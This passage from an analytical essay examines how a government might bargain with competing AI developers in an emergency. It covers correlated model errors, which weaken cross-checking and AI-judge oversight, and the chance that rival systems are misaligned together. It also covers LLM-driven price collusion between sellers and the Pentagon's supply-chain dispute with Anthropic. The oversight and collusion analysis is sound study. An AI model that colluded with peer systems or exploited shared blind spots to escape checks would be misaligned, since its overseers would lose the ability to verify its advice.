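The best closed systems need a lot of computing too. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' general index (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). A government with one question could easily afford that, but running a war might involve millions of such tasks. A developer with little spare capacity might have to cut off other customers, which would make the rescue more expensive to provide and so raise the lowest concession it would accept.

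### Rivals that make the same mistakes

Even if a principal finds two systems that are equally good and available, they may be too similar to check each other's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that chose at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

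Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. To keep the concession down, a principal needs a second system nearly as good as the best one, but that system is likely to make many of the same errors.

Suppose each of two systems misjudges one war plan in ten, and each misjudged plan has three equally likely wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both give the same wrong advice on about one plan in 300. If each system also misjudges half of the plans the other gets wrong, and their wrong answers then match 60% of the time, both give the same wrong advice on three plans in 100, and the principal would take their agreement as confirmation.

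Asking a third AI system to choose between the bids might not help. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are after allowing for the agreement their accuracy alone would produce. Mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A principal that used one developer's system to compare bids might therefore favour the rescuer most like that system.

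Both studies looked at answers to questions, so they don't show that misaligned goals are equally correlated. Two systems can make the same mistakes in mathematics while having different goals. But developers use similar training methods and much of the same text, and distillation passes one model's habits directly to another, so it would be unwise to assume that two systems' chances of being misaligned are independent. With a 20% chance each, both would be misaligned 4% of the time if the risks were independent, and 20% of the time if the two systems always failed together.

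### When rescuers get their terms from the same model

Similarity among rival AI systems can also raise what the principal must concede. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers that ask the same language model what to charge. The language model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and how closely its recommendations follow that tendency can vary. Its developer periodically retrains it, which changes the tendency.

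If the recommendations follow the tendency only loosely, prices always end up competitive. If they follow it more closely than a certain threshold, prices can settle at either the competitive or the collusive level, depending on the model's initial tendency. If they follow it perfectly, the sellers end up colluding fully unless the model started out never recommending high prices. Retraining less often on larger batches makes collusion more stable once it has begun, because it averages out the chance results that might have restored competition.

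For example, suppose two rescuers share a model that recommends demanding either 100 or 60. A rescue costs 10, the lower demand wins, and each rescuer wins half of the ties. If both always get the same recommendation, each earns 45 on average when they demand 100 and 25 when they demand 60, so retraining on profits would favour 100. Now suppose each rescuer gets its own recommendation at random, with equal chances of 100 and 60. A demand of 100 wins only when the other rescuer also demands 100, and then only half the time, so it earns 22.50 on average. A demand of 60 earns 37.50, so retraining would favour 60.

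A developer that makes its model more consistent, which most customers would welcome, could therefore unintentionally make collusion more likely. The drift takes many rounds of retraining, so it couldn't happen during a single rescue. But a model that had advised thousands of ordinary sellers might already recommend high prices when two rescuers first consulted it. Cao and Hu's result is theoretical and doesn't show that any current model has drifted this way.

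### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude is a real case of a government bargaining with one of several capable developers. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in addition to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

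According to the Pentagon, three rivals were more willing to accept its terms. If Anthropic had cared only about the contract, this competition should have made it drop its conditions. It kept them, evidently because it valued them more than the contract. It could also afford to lose the business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81.3 billion, although the company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in sales.

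The rivals may also have helped the Pentagon by making it easier to break with Anthropic, though it didn't do so immediately. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. By November, Michael said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". Having other suppliers probably mattered less in the first weeks than later, because replacing a system already in use takes time.

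Unlike ordinary buyers, the Pentagon could also stop its contractors from using Claude, by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This made refusal much more expensive for Anthropic than losing one contract.

A government can also hurt itself by blacklisting a developer. Suppose three systems offer rescues worth 100, 90 and 40, each at a cost of 10. With all three bidding, the government concedes 20 to the best system and keeps 80. If it has excluded that system, the second-best can demand 60, and the government keeps 30. A desperate government would probably lift the ban, but by then it might have removed the system from its networks.

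The August ruling in Anthropic's favour found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. The September ruling, decided by two votes to one, upheld the other designation, which was made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered Claude "subject to manipulation" because Anthropic had trained it and could in theory send updates. The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment. The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any developer that maintains its own model.

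On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December.

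The Pentagon wasn't facing defeat, so the case can't show how much a desperate government would concede. Such a government might have accepted Anthropic's conditions at once, unless it needed autonomous weapons to survive.

The case shows that a developer with rivals can still hold to a condition it values more than the sale. It also shows how much pressure a state can put on a company in its jurisdiction. If the September ruling stands, American developers will know that they could lose the business of every defence contractor if they insist on their terms. They might demand less in a real emergency, or they might avoid military work, which would leave the government with fewer rescuers.
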